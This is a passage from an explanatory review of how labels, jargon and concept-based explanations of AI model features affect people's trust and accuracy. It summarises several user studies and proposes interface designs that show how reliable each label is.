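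Familiar words may be even more persuasive. *Explaining without Information* found that people rated explanations higher when they contained labels in common use, even if the label only renamed what it was supposed to explain. A doubtful feature could therefore seem more credible under a standard medical term than under the name "feature 212", because doctors already use the term.

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, even when the researchers had invented the terms, but it had no such effect on complete explanations. Participants could tell that a circular explanation had a gap, but they assumed that any jargon in it filled the gap. Explaining the goldfinch score with an x-feature that merely copied it would be circular, and an impressive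 name for the feature could hide this.

These experiments used short written explanations of behaviour and science, so the size of the effect could be quite different for a bar chart or a list of concepts. The AI studies found little sign of a general rise in trust. In the highway study, confidence and satisfaction were much the same with and without reward bars. In both of Bogani and colleagues' studies, overall trust in the model didn't differ significantly between people who saw concepts and people who saw only the answer. People who changed concepts gave one lower rating, for whether the system could do better than a novice.

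Blackjack players agreed with the model on 87% of moves where they changed a concept and 77% of other moves, but they didn't play significantly better when they made changes. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing concepts can lead people to trust a model too much. Doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 66% of images where they changed a concept and 82% of other images. Furby and colleagues suggest that changing concepts helped the doctors adjust their trust to the model's real accuracy. But doctors probably change concepts mainly when they already doubt the diagnosis, which would produce the same difference.

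A direct test would require fairly few resources. Researchers could show three groups the same feature with the same examples, giving one group a correct label, another a plausible but wrong label, and the third only a number. If the group with the wrong label were as confident as the group with the correct one but predicted the feature's behavior less well, the label would be creating unwarranted confidence.

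### Presenting labels to readers

Readers can check a label against examples shown beside it, provided the examples include weak activations and misses as well as the strongest cases. The railway study is a reason to tell readers what kind of variation to expect, since they may otherwise mistake a broad concept for a broken one.

An interface could also show how often the label fits, as in "eye (6 of 10 checked images)", so that readers can see how far to rely on it. It should also show the model's confidence in its answer, which is a separate measure. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a finding that individual explanations didn't improve people's performance significantly more than showing the model's confidence alone.

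Some features should be left unnamed. In a study of 72 people for *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), participants named sets of images in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern" if they couldn't. They also picked the odd one out of five images, which tests whether people can recognise a set's theme without having to name it. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues kept unnamed features in the explanation as "other". If an interface drops these features, the remaining labels appear to account for the whole decision.

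*AnyBottle*, whose concept names come from an automated agent, recommends human review before anyone uses such names in important decisions. It also warns that a plausible explanation can build unwarranted trust whether or not it is accurate. This can happen to reviewers too. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon lost some of its appeal after people tried to answer a follow-up question or write their own explanation. Reviewers could similarly have to predict which of several new images will activate a feature before they accept its label.

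Finally, readers need help using what the interface shows. Bogani and colleagues kept their model to six concepts for this reason. People who saw an early version of the attention graphs took 140% longer than people with no explanation, but their predictions were no better. They used much of that time to match the covered image to the pictures in the graph. Adding interactive arrows that pointed to the most similar pictures cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy from 66% to 86%.
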